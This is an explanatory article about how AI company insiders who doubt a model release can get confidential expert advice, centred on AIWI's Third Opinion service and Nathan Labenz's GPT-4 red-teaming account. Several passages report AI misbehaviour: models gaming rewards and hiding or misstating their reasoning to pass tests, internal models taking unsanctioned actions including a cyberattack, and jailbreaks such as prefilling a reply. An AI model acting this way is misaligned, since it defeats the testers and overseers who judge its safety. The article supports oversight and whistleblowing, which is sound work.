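# Confidential outside advice for AI company staff who doubt a release decision

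## Doubting a release from inside an AI company

AI companies test their most capable models in private, then decide whether, and on what conditions, to release them to the public or for wide use inside the company. Most of the evidence behind a release decision stays within the company, so the people best placed to notice a mistake are insiders, meaning employees and contractors with non-public knowledge of a model. An insider may doubt that a model is ready but not be sure, perhaps because they have seen one worrying test and none of the fixes under way, or cannot tell a serious fault from an ordinary one.

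An insider who doubts a release decision can keep quiet or escalate, which means taking the concern past a manager to senior management, the board, a regulator or the public. Either can be a serious mistake. The insider can also ask an independent adviser, in confidence, whether the concern is well founded before deciding. This is a third opinion, after the insider's own and the employer's. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, has run a service for this since late 2024. Before that, insiders who wanted such advice had to arrange it themselves. Nathan Labenz did so and later described the experience at length.

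### Testing GPT-4 in 2022

Nathan Labenz founded Waymark, which makes video advertisements with generative AI and was then a small customer of OpenAI. He told his story in November 2023 in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and on his podcast. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, rebroadcast a long extract on its own podcast.

In August 2022 OpenAI gave him an early look at the model it later released as GPT-4. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and staff invited him to the red team, a group of outsiders who probe a model for dangerous behaviour. By his count the team had about thirty members, half of them active. He worked on it unpaid for two months, about 80 hours a week.

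OpenAI had trained the first version the group received only to be helpful. The model learned to earn high scores from human raters by satisfying their requests, and nothing in that training taught it to refuse harmful ones. When Labenz posed as an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, the model proposed assassinating people in the field and named some. Staff assured him that they would not release the model in this form.

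Late in the project, Labenz tested a "safety" version of the model, which OpenAI expected to refuse every prohibited kind of request. It refused a blunt question about mass killing, but when Labenz wrote the first few words of its reply in an agreeable tone, it continued from there and answered. Other simple tricks also worked within minutes. OpenAI staff replied that they could not reproduce the fault and asked whether he was using the right version, and he sent them screenshots.

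He thought GPT-4 was too weak to do catastrophic harm even without safeguards, and he told OpenAI that he supported its launch, but he worried about the trend. GPT-4 was much more capable than the previous model, the controls he could see hardly worked, and a stronger model would follow. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for release, and what it would do if it could not control later models. Staff told him that they had a plan but could not discuss it. He replied that this put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. They neither encouraged him to do so nor forbade it.

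He had not decided whom to tell, and he asked a few friends in AI safety research for advice. He also wanted what he later called calibration, which meant matching his confidence in the concern to the evidence for it. The friends had heard rumours of the model but no credible account of it. They agreed that the gap between its abilities and its controls looked worrying. Nearly all of them advised him to speak to someone on the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI and to stay inside the organisation for the time being, and they put him in touch with a board member.

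The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but she had never used it. She was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Labenz urged her to try it and to look into the state of the controls. She thanked him and said she would.

Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team removed Labenz in a video meeting, saying he had been talking to people outside OpenAI. A fellow red team member he had consulted had told them. The director then wrote that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would take the matter up internally. In August 2025, when he interviewed AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Labenz said he had begun to help METR, an independent evaluator that was also testing GPT-4, and had asked whether he could continue. He recalled staff saying that they would consider whom METR worked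 with when they came to renew its access.

He considered going to the press or a member of Congress but decided to wait. Some weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Users could break its safeguards, but they held far better than the ones he had tested. He concluded that the company had been more serious than its silence had led him to believe. Some of his doubts remained. During the project he had reported a prompt that made GPT-4 act as a criminal coaxing personal details out of a victim, and it kept working in every version until November 2023.

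This is all Labenz's account, including OpenAI's side as he remembers it. He says staff later acknowledged that they had learned from this first round and would do some things differently. He warns that he has gone over the director's words so often that his memory of them may be off. He has also since given AIWI money and time, so his remark that he would have used its service comes from a supporter. Still, the account hardly flatters him, since he says he read the situation too pessimistically.

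Part of what he inferred from his correct observation was wrong, and the friends could not have corrected it because they knew nothing of OpenAI's plans either. But they steered him to the board. He said in 2025 that he might otherwise have gone to the press, which he thinks would have been the wrong decision. Talking to them also gave OpenAI its reason to remove him.

### How companies decide, and where a doubt can go

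Release decisions have become more formal since then. Companies differ in the details, but most follow roughly the same steps. Teams inside the company test a nearly finished model for dangerous abilities and for the strength of its safeguards, often alongside outside evaluators. An internal safety group then weighs the results against the company's written safety policy and recommends release, delay or further safeguards. Executives decide, and the board or one of its committees oversees them.

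The outside testing, at least, had improved a good deal by August 2025. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-5, Labenz credited the company with using a much larger red team and letting testers automate their work. METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, could now read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI told METR details of the model's development that testing alone would not reveal. Koch believed METR had four weeks before the launch. For GPT-4, about six months passed between the end of training and release.

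Information loses detail as it moves up through such a process. A tester sees the raw behaviour but may know nothing of the planned fixes, and so can doubt a release because they lack context. A director may instead see a demonstration, as in 2022, and can be comfortable with the release because they haven't seen the detail.

Koch sorts the ways of raising a concern into three:

- **Internal:** the insider goes to a manager, an executive, a reporting office or the board.
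- **Regulator:** the insider goes to a public authority.
- **Public:** the insider goes to the world at large, usually through a journalist.

Most people seem to raise concerns internally first. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2021 report on its whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisations. The recipients had successfully reported securities violations, so the figure applies only loosely to AI companies. *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's post launching the same campaign, gives a separate reason to expect the pattern there: research and engineering depend on discussion, and staff raise objections as part of the job.

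That makes the first step easy to miss. A researcher who disagrees with a manager and goes one level up has begun to escalate without thinking of it that way. Koch found that earlier AI whistleblowers often had not seen themselves as whistleblowers at that stage. Their employers may see it differently, as when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he took security concerns to its board.

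Going to a regulator takes more work for the insider, who has to find an authority with power over the conduct and then explain the problem to it. Koch imagines a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, who is confused by a finding and has to explain it to a state attorney general. Contact details are getting easier to find. According to a January 2026 report in The Information, quoted by AIWI, OpenAI's revised policy puts the compliance team in charge of internal reports and links to the California Attorney General's whistleblowing hotline.

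AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 selected anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which concerned AI safety. AIWI notes elsewhere that insiders made those 16 through journalists. The list shows that insiders take this public route, but it is weak evidence of how many do, because AIWI chose the cases and would be unlikely to hear about a tip that no journalist used.

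The order in which someone tries these routes matters because, as Labenz reflected, a person who keeps a concern inside the company can still make it public later, but can't take it back once it is published. Publishing first can also cost money. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and Koch recalled that it has withheld payment where the information was already public. But an insider who has doubts a few days before a launch has little time to wait.

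### Why the doubt is hard to settle alone

Much of what worries people in AI companies is legal, or nobody can say whether it is, so the problem can be harder to identify than a plain breach of the law. In 2025, AIWI's representative told a reader of *Call on AI Companies* that no law yet covered many of the risks at issue. Someone who reported a breach of the company's own safety policy might have no protection unless the company had promised it in an enforceable form.

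The standards for judging a release are not firm either. Koch told Labenz that a leading company had no working monitoring for three to four weeks after a major release. How serious that was depends on how dangerous you think the model is, and Koch thought it roughly tolerable in 2025 but much less so for future models. Labenz mentioned that Anthropic had changed its safety policy a couple of days before a big launch, which he found weird but not necessarily wrong. Employees who saw either event from the inside would have had much the same trouble judging it.

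Seniority does not seem to help. A senior member of one company's safety staff told Koch's team that being unable to judge the severity of risks was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated it lower. Koch guesses that this is because junior staff work on concrete problems while senior staff have to decide which problems matter, but he notes that the sample was small.

Insiders also have few people to ask. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, and companies increasingly compartmentalize what those people know. Labenz cited a former OpenAI employee who often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. An insider who wants a competent second opinion will therefore mostly have to ask colleagues, who have the same employer and may not be cleared to know the facts, or outsiders, who do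 not know them.

### What insiders have told AIWI

AIWI tried to measure some of this in a survey of insiders, which was still open when Koch described the first results in The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025. About half of the respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge a risk. More than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. All respondents had little or no confidence that government would understand a report or act on it. Fifty-five percent worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy, but these respondents did not know that it existed or where to find it.

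Koch gave these percentages without saying how many people had answered, and AIWI's campaign page, which quotes some of the respondents, doesn't give the number either. The missing number matters most for the unanimous result. If ten randomly chosen insiders all gave the same answer, up to about a quarter of all insiders could still disagree, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With a hundred respondents, that share would fall to 3 percent.

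The sample was also not random. AIWI sent separate links for each company through its own network and later added a public call. People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions are probably more worried, and more distrustful of official channels, than their colleagues. The finding on support organisations is more reliable, because these respondents should know more about such organisations than the average employee, and nearly all of them still could not name one. The survey is good evidence that some insiders doubt their own judgement and do not know whom to ask. It cannot be used to estimate what share of the workforce they make up or to rank companies.

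A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, should be easier to interpret. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks how people evaluate concerns and what stops them from speaking up. To keep out impostors without taking names, AIWI uses controlled entry links and small questions that only someone working at these companies could answer. Verifying respondents makes it harder to keep them anonymous. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but the same page lists metadata on how people complete the survey among its checks, and a nervous respondent may well notice the inconsistency. Only employees can take part, which excludes outside testers like Labenz. AIWI has said it will publish a report.

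### The same doubt in late 2026

Labenz thought his model was safe enough but worried about its successors, while some insiders now worry about their companies' current models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some fear that executives will put profit first.

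Two of the technical reasons they gave affect how far anyone can trust a release test. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tasks, and more capable models get better at getting the reward by cheating. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or give a misleading version of it. If so, a model may pass because it is safe or because it tailored its behaviour to what the testers were looking for, and an insider with full access to the results could still be unsure which.

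Keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk. Fortune (2026) reported that models being tested internally at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. It also reported that researchers had grown so concerned that more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter in July. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

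"Many employees" is imprecise, and people who take such worries to a reporter are likely to be among the more alarmed. But the sources disagreed, with some thinking the control problem was fixable and others wanting the companies to stop training new models. A doubtful employee who asks around will find informed colleagues to support either view.

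## What a third opinion is and who has proposed one

A third-opinion channel is a standing arrangement through which insiders can get a third opinion. It has to meet four conditions:

- **Independence:** the adviser does not work for the employer or answer to it.
- **Confidentiality:** the adviser either doesn't know who is asking or has promised to keep the exchange private.
- **Judgement:** the adviser gives an opinion on the facts as the insider describes them, and does not investigate.
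- **Control:** the insider decides what to do with the answer, and may do nothing.

The adviser does not investigate, so they can only say whether the concern is serious on the assumption that the insider has described it correctly. But since the adviser has no reason to interview anyone or request documents, the employer need not find out that someone asked for advice.

Leaving the decision with the insider makes it easier for them to ask early. If asking could set off a process they couldn't stop, they would want to be fairly sure first, and by then an opinion would be less useful to them.

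### An evaluator with a week to decide

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator who tests new models for an AI company learns that the final version of the next model got three days of safety testing, although the company had promised ten. The release is a week away.

She doesn't know whether this matters. The final version may be almost identical to an earlier one that the team tested at length, in which case three days could be plenty. Or the company may have trained the model further since then, so the earlier results are a poor guide to the final version. She also doesn't know who shortened the tests, or whether the executives who will approve the release know.

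She may be able to find out some of this by asking colleagues. But even with all the facts, she would have to judge whether three days is enough. An outside expert could help by telling her which changes to a model make older test results unreliable, and which tests nobody can run properly in three days. She could ask when a developer can rely on tests of an earlier version, without naming the company or the model.

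### Where else she could turn

The evaluator has other people she could talk to, but none of them quite meets all four conditions.

| Contact | Independent of the employer | Confidential | Judges without investigating | Insider keeps the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company whistleblower hotline | No | Usually | No | No |
| Ombuds | Partly | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | Yes | Partly: on the law | Yes |
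| Outside safety evaluation | Partly | Not for the insider | No | No |
| Friend | Depends on the friend | Only by goodwill | Yes | Usually |

Hotlines are becoming common. In 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* listed an anonymous "integrity hotline" among the ways for staff to raise concerns. California has required certain AI companies to set up anonymous channels since the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. If the evaluator used a hotline, the company could look at the test records and ask why the team stopped after three days, which no outside adviser can do. But she would have to report her suspicion before finding out whether it was justified. The company would then decide who investigates and who hears about it. If only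 a handful of people knew that the team had stopped after three days, an anonymous report would not hide her identity for long.

Talking to an ombuds would be less of a commitment. An ombuds is a neutral contact whom the company usually pays but keeps outside its management chain. The ombuds could tell her informally who controls the test schedule and how to raise the question without accusing anyone, but is unlikely to know whether three days is enough.

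An employee's own lawyer would keep what she said confidential under legal privilege and would leave the decision to her. But the lawyer would advise on whether the company broke the law and whether the law would protect her if she reported it. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that insiders often expect lawyers not to understand the technical problem. AIWI says on its *Contact Hub*, a directory of organisations that support whistleblowers, that most of these organisations have no in-house AI expertise, and it offers to supply experts. It adds that most will help people who aren't yet sure that anyone has broken a law. A lawyer working with such an expert would come very close to a third-opinion channel.

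Outside evaluators such as METR have the expertise, and sometimes the model access, to run the missing tests in principle. However, the company invites them in and controls what they see, and they owe their findings to the company rather than to one worried employee. Staff may also be afraid to talk to them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on having outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety policies, warns that employees might worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. Its remedies include private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous and a clear explanation from management of what staff may share.

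The worry is reasonable. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Balesni says he learned that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak's job had included talking to METR, as he was the technical contact for it during the investigation of the Hugging Face cyberattack. The evaluator in the invented example would have a much weaker justification for talking to outsiders.

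The remaining option is a friend who knows the field, who could answer her the same evening but has made no formal promise to keep quiet. The company could also hold the conversation against her, and if she asks in writing, it could find the question much later, when it has a reason to look. OpenAI removed Labenz from the GPT-4 red team on the grounds that he had talked to people outside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing him was a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, summarised his account and noted that OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

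### A Right to Warn

The best-known proposal for an outside channel is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024 and signed by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking concerns to anyone except the companies, and that ordinary whistleblower law did little for people worried about risks that were still legal.

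The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would support a culture of open criticism as long as staff protect trade secrets. They would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would not punish people who go public with confidential information after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous route first once an adequate one existed, but wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until then.

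William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, described the independent organisation more fully in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that the company should give it no incentive to downplay problems, and that it should have a duty to protect what insiders share. Ideally it would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought a company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. In his example of a good system, a concern goes anonymously and at the same time to every board member, to a regulator if relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may want to keep the matter quiet.

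This would give insiders independent expertise and anonymity, but it is a way of reporting a concern, and the board would have the concern by the time the expert had formed a view. The hypothetical evaluator would have escalated her concern before learning whether it warranted escalation.

It might also be too slow for her. Saunders imagines a policy that gives the company 30 days to say how it will address a concern, after which an employee who has heard nothing may talk to a reporter. With release a week away, the model could be in use for more than three weeks before the company had to answer her.

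Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the letter for a different reason. In remarks that Zvi reproduced, he agreed that whistleblower protections were sensible but said the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. The signatories had tried to prevent this by asking staff to reveal no more than necessary and to use the anonymous route first. But Achiam had a point, because that route did not exist yet, and until it did, each employee would have had to decide what to disclose. He thought a policy limited to discussing risk without confidential material would have been enough. An employee who asks an outside expert a general question, without revealing company secrets, would roughly be following such a policy.

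### A number to call

Saunders also wanted insiders to be able to check a concern informally with an expert before taking such a high-stakes step. On 16 September 2024, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a similar idea, a hotline on which volunteers would advise AI company staff, in MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024). The next day, Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that insiders needed "a clear point of contact" as well as legal protection, according to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

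Frazier's hotline differs from company hotlines because the caller wants advice and has not yet decided to report anything. It would appeal to the invented evaluator because it is fast. She could describe her problem in general terms in one call and still have most of the week left. The quality of the advice would depend on who was volunteering, since judging a test schedule takes someone who has run such tests.

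Frazier also suggests that the hotline could escalate urgent cases, which may go beyond giving an opinion. If the adviser needs the caller's consent to escalate, the caller still gets an opinion and then decides whether to accept further help. An adviser who escalates without consent takes that decision away from the caller, probably breaks the promise of confidentiality, and turns the call into a report, even if the caller only meant to ask a question.

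There is a serious argument for letting the adviser break the caller's confidence. If the adviser becomes convinced that a release will hurt people and the caller is too frightened to act, staying silent protects the caller but leaves others at risk. A narrow exception for imminent danger, explained before the call begins, would be fairer than one that callers discover afterwards.

But the exception would be hard to apply. The adviser has heard only one side and can't investigate, and almost any doubt about a release sounds urgent a few days before launch. The evaluator might call to ask whether three days of testing is enough, and the adviser might report her concern to a regulator the day before a colleague could have told her that an almost identical version had passed the full ten days of tests. People who expected this would call later or not at all, and those with the most alarming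 concerns would have the most reason not to call. A hotline that can act without the caller's consent may still be worth having, but it is a reporting line that also gives advice. A third-opinion channel would have to let the caller decide whether to escalate, even if the adviser strongly urged it.

### Why trust the adviser?

Zach Stein-Perlman offered something simpler in 2024. He ran AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked what AI companies did about safety and described what he thought they should do. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, he invited staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta AI, and people seriously considering jobs there, to book confidential calls with him. He offered to answer questions about the companies' safety policies, commitments and actions, because he thought companies had reasons to mislead their own staff as well as the public.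 He also offered to introduce people who knew of wrongdoing to former employees, employment lawyers and media advisers. He called the service experimental and promised to run it for at least a month.

This could have suited the invented evaluator quite well, because Stein-Perlman might have known whether her company had ever publicly made the ten-day promise and what its competitors had promised. He could not have told her much about the model.

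A reader asked Stein-Perlman whether he had strong evidence that he was unusually trustworthy with confidential conversations, since callers would be risking a lot. The reader wanted the service to exist but thought that someone with a long public reputation for discretion should probably run it. Another commenter said they would be shocked if Stein-Perlman leaked anything, but did not believe he had much experience handling confidential information. Stein-Perlman replied that he could not really prove his trustworthiness, but that potential whistleblowers could get good advice without trusting him, because others, including the journalist Kelsey Piper, were publicly willing to talk to them. He added that he would ideally have a proper system for anonymous communication.

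To his credit, he was candid, but the exchange shows the weakness of a service that relies on personal trust. An insider who doesn't already know the adviser has only the adviser's word to go on, and the people who most need such a channel have no well-placed friends who could vouch for him.

An organisation can do better by publishing its rules, making its experts sign confidentiality terms, and using software that hides who is asking. These measures make it more formal, but I think it can still offer an informal conversation, because the insider cares about whether the conversation itself has official consequences. A body with a constitution, a budget and strict security can still give an opinion without starting a case or leaving a lasting file.

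The harder problem arises when the same body also has a public role. Saunders's independent organisation would warn the public when it had received enough worrying reports, so an insider who only wanted advice might find their question counted as evidence against their employer. Because so few people work on any one model, even a vague public statement about rushed testing, made a week before a launch, could help the company identify the evaluator. Psst, one of the organisations in AIWI's directory, openly offers to match similar reports so that several people can blow the whistle together. That is fine for people who have signed up for it. A body that wanted both to give advice and to collect reports would have to keep questions separate from reports, and move something from one to the other only when the insider agreed.

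AIWI's service, Third Opinion, follows the informal model. The organisation, then called OAISIS, announced it on 12 December 2024 in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*. In *Launching Third Opinion*, a post to the online forum LessWrong, the founders say it is "not quite" a whistleblowing service. They say that insiders who use it have no duty to act on the answer, and that they share questions only with consent, though a court might force them to hand over data they had not yet deleted. As described, the service meets all four conditions. The difficulty for someone in the evaluator's position is speed, since gathering expert answers can take several weeks, according to AIWI's *Third Opinion* page. AIWI says it can try to go faster when time is short.

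### Proposals since 2025

The main proposals of the past two years would either make it safer to report a concern or give outsiders more access to the companies. Neither change would do much to help an employee who is still unsure whether their concern is justified.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health and safety, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that such a danger exists, and an expert's opinion could help her judge whether her belief is reasonable. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators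 whom companies hire on contract to test their models. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced a nearly identical proposal, as an amendment to a defence bill, that does cover contractors.

The White House accord of September 2026 takes the other approach. In one of its four commitments, companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, as Koch and his co-authors describe. Auditors might discover the shortened tests without help from the company's own evaluator, which would spare her the decision. But if they didn't, or if they arrived after the release, she would be no better off.

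The proposal that would most directly help an employee who doubts a release decision came from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI fired. Their open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Their jobs had involved such contact, and they asked for rules on collaboration rather than a private advice service. Still, with clear rules, an employee could know in advance whether she may ask an outside researcher a general question about test length, and what she must leave out.

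## How the Third Opinion service works

Without clear company rules, an employee has to decide for herself what she can safely ask an outsider. Third Opinion is a free service that helps her write a question that contains nothing confidential, finds experts to answer it, and passes messages between her and the experts. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that his team developed the service with one of the OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024.

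### From question to answer

An insider first checks that the question fits the service. AIWI asks whether it concerns the development or use of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and whether the employer may be acting against the public interest, now or in the future. The concern should not be public yet, and the insider should be worried about approaching experts directly. Anyone who is unsure can submit the question anyway. The invented evaluator would meet all these criteria, and AIWI's list of example topics includes the adequacy of testing.

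The question must not contain confidential or personal information, or reveal who the insider is or where they work. AIWI suggests considering whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could tell who sent it. Within those limits, the question should be as specific as possible, because a vague one may get a generic answer or none.

The insider submits the question through GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and nonprofits use to receive anonymous tips. AIWI's version works only over Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. AIWI advises insiders not to use a work computer and to disguise their writing style by having a language model on their own machine rewrite the text. AIWI stores no email addresses, so it can't notify the insider of a reply. The insider gets a login code and has to check back every day or two.

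AIWI then arranges a call with the insider over anonymous calling software, with the camera off and no real names. They refine the question and discuss who could answer it. The insider has to say what type of organisation they work for, but not which one, so that AIWI can avoid experts with ties to it. If AIWI knows only that the insider works for a large AI developer, it can't tell which developer's consultants to avoid, so it can be sure of avoiding them only by ruling out anyone with ties to any large AI developer.

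AIWI recruits experts for each question, often at the insider's suggestion, from universities, think tanks, law and independent research, rather than keeping a standing panel. Experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. They may not disclose the question, the answers or that these came through Third Opinion, but they may use what they learn in their own research. AIWI argues that it could not realistically forbid this, because anyone qualified to answer is probably already working on the subject. It also tells experts never to advise anyone to break a contract, so an expert who thought the insider should break a confidentiality agreement could not say so.

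By default, the insider does not learn the experts' names. The insider can ask for them, and each expert may agree or refuse. The insider can also insist that AIWI send the question only to people whose names they know.

AIWI passes the answers back through the same tool and relays follow-up questions. If there is time and everyone agrees, it can add a Delphi round, in which the experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. This lets them clear up misunderstandings, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, so an insider who doesn't log in during that time could lose the answer. The insider can also ask AIWI to delete the conversation earlier.

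### What to ask

AIWI suggests three kinds of question. A threshold question asks where acceptable practice ends, or which signs would justify immediate escalation. A benchmark question asks what leading companies do, and the experts answer it from public information only. An evaluation question asks how worrying some behaviour would be in a given context, and what would make it more or less worrying. A benchmark question can show that a company's practice differs from its competitors', but those competitors may all have low standards, so an insider will usually want to ask a threshold question as well.

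AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at the fictional Omega AI Labs. Omega does not publish the evaluations it runs on its models. Tom suspects this is inadequate for a company of its size, but he may be overreacting, and he doesn't want outsiders to learn about it. He asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" and finds a reply when he logs in again two days later.

In the call, Tom and the team replace this with three questions: which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes its evaluations, when it should or should not publish them, and what precedents leading labs have set. Tom names two researchers whose opinions he would like, and the team adds a third. Gathering the answers takes three weeks. Tom then applies them to his own situation and uses them to argue inside the company for a change of policy.

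This case is easy because many companies face the same choice, so Tom loses little by asking about it in general terms, and because the policy will still be there in three weeks. He also picked two of his three experts, which is a sensible way to find competent people but would let him pick people who already agree with him.

### Rewriting the evaluator's question

The evaluator's task is harder because her doubt depends on details that only a few people know. She has to remove most of those details to comply with the policy.

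| Edit | Question after the edit | What the experts can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| None | "My company promised ten days of safety testing on the final version of its next model. It got three, and the release is in a week. Is that safe?" | |
| Remove the employer and the date | "A company promised ten days of safety testing on the final version of a model, but it got three. Is that safe?" | Look up the company's safety policy and earlier models, or see that the question is urgent |
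| Remove the promise and the numbers | "A company tested the final version of a model for much less time than planned. Is that safe?" | Tell three days out of ten from eight out of ten, or take the broken promise into account |
| Remove the event | "When can a developer release a model after only a short test of the final version?" | Know that this has happened anywhere |

The first edit does limited damage, since she can still tell AIWI that she needs a quick answer. The second does more damage, but she can't avoid it, because the shortened test is confidential and a colleague who read "three days instead of ten" would know at once which company it was about. The third edit is necessary because even "much less time than planned" describes something that happened inside a company.

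The last version is safe to send but hardly worth answering. She now has to add detail that gives nothing away, and AIWI's three forms are useful for this. She might ask:

- After a developer has tested one version of a frontier model at length, which later changes make those results a poor guide to the final version?
- Which safety tests are unreliable if they run for less than a week?
- How long have leading developers publicly reported testing their final versions?
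- How worrying would a short final test be if the later changes were small? What if they included a lot of further training?

The last item calls for two answers because she doesn't know which situation she is in. Once she finds out, she can use the answer that applies.

Experts could answer the benchmark question partly from public records. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that outside testers have reported. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. Three days looks short beside these periods, but the comparison is rough at best because the figures leave out the companies' own testing. The figures also make her somewhat harder to identify,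 since a question about tests of less than a week could have come from several companies.

The threshold questions have no settled answer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies wait a fixed period, initially ten days, before using a new version of a model internally for anything except safety testing. The period could start with the final version or with an earlier one that is similar enough. annawang expects the wait to grow, because more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short test, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies of a model work together. This is one person's proposal, not an industry norm. Still, an expert who answered along these lines would tell the evaluator to find out next how much the final version differs from the one her team tested at length.

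### Weeks to answer, days to release

Tom can wait three weeks, but the evaluator has only seven days, which would be tight even for a hurried consultation. Suppose she submits her question on a Monday and finds a reply on Wednesday, as Tom did. If the call is on Thursday, AIWI would have to find experts and get them to accept its terms by Friday. Tom's experts took a few days to answer, so hers might reply the following Monday, the day of the release. She would have no time for follow-up questions, let alone a Delphi round.

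AIWI is also small. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *About AIWI* lists ten people, including three volunteers and the managing director of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German nonprofit that hosts the project. The experts also have other jobs.

A three-week wait is longer than outside testers had in total for some of the models in miclchen's list. A tester with eight days who notices a problem on the fourth has four days left. Unless AIWI can answer urgent questions much faster than it did in Tom's case, the service will suit doubts about policy better than doubts about a particular launch.

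The best way around this is to ask early. None of the evaluator's rewritten questions mentions a particular model, so she could have sent them months earlier, when she joined the testing team. AIWI accepts concerns about what an employer might do in the future, but someone with no concern would not meet its criteria. She could then have compared the answers with the facts as soon as she heard that testing had stopped after three days.

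If she has left it too late, she could go straight to a lawyer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Get help with your legal fees* advises people in urgent cases to contact several support organisations at once and to tell each one that they are doing so. A lawyer can also consult technical experts, but would have to find them first, and might be no more able than AIWI to do that in a week.

An answer that arrives after launch can still be useful, because the company may have more decisions to make about the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it within days because of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic redeployed the model the next day. An employee who had asked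 a question a week before the launch and waited three weeks would have had an answer on 23 June, in time for the decision to redeploy. Governments rarely intervene like this. More often, a late answer would help the employee argue for further tests after release or a better schedule next time.

### What is left for the insider to judge

The experts do not investigate, so the evaluator would not learn whether her company's model is ready even from a prompt answer. In AIWI's example, Tom has to apply the guidance himself because only he knows his circumstances.

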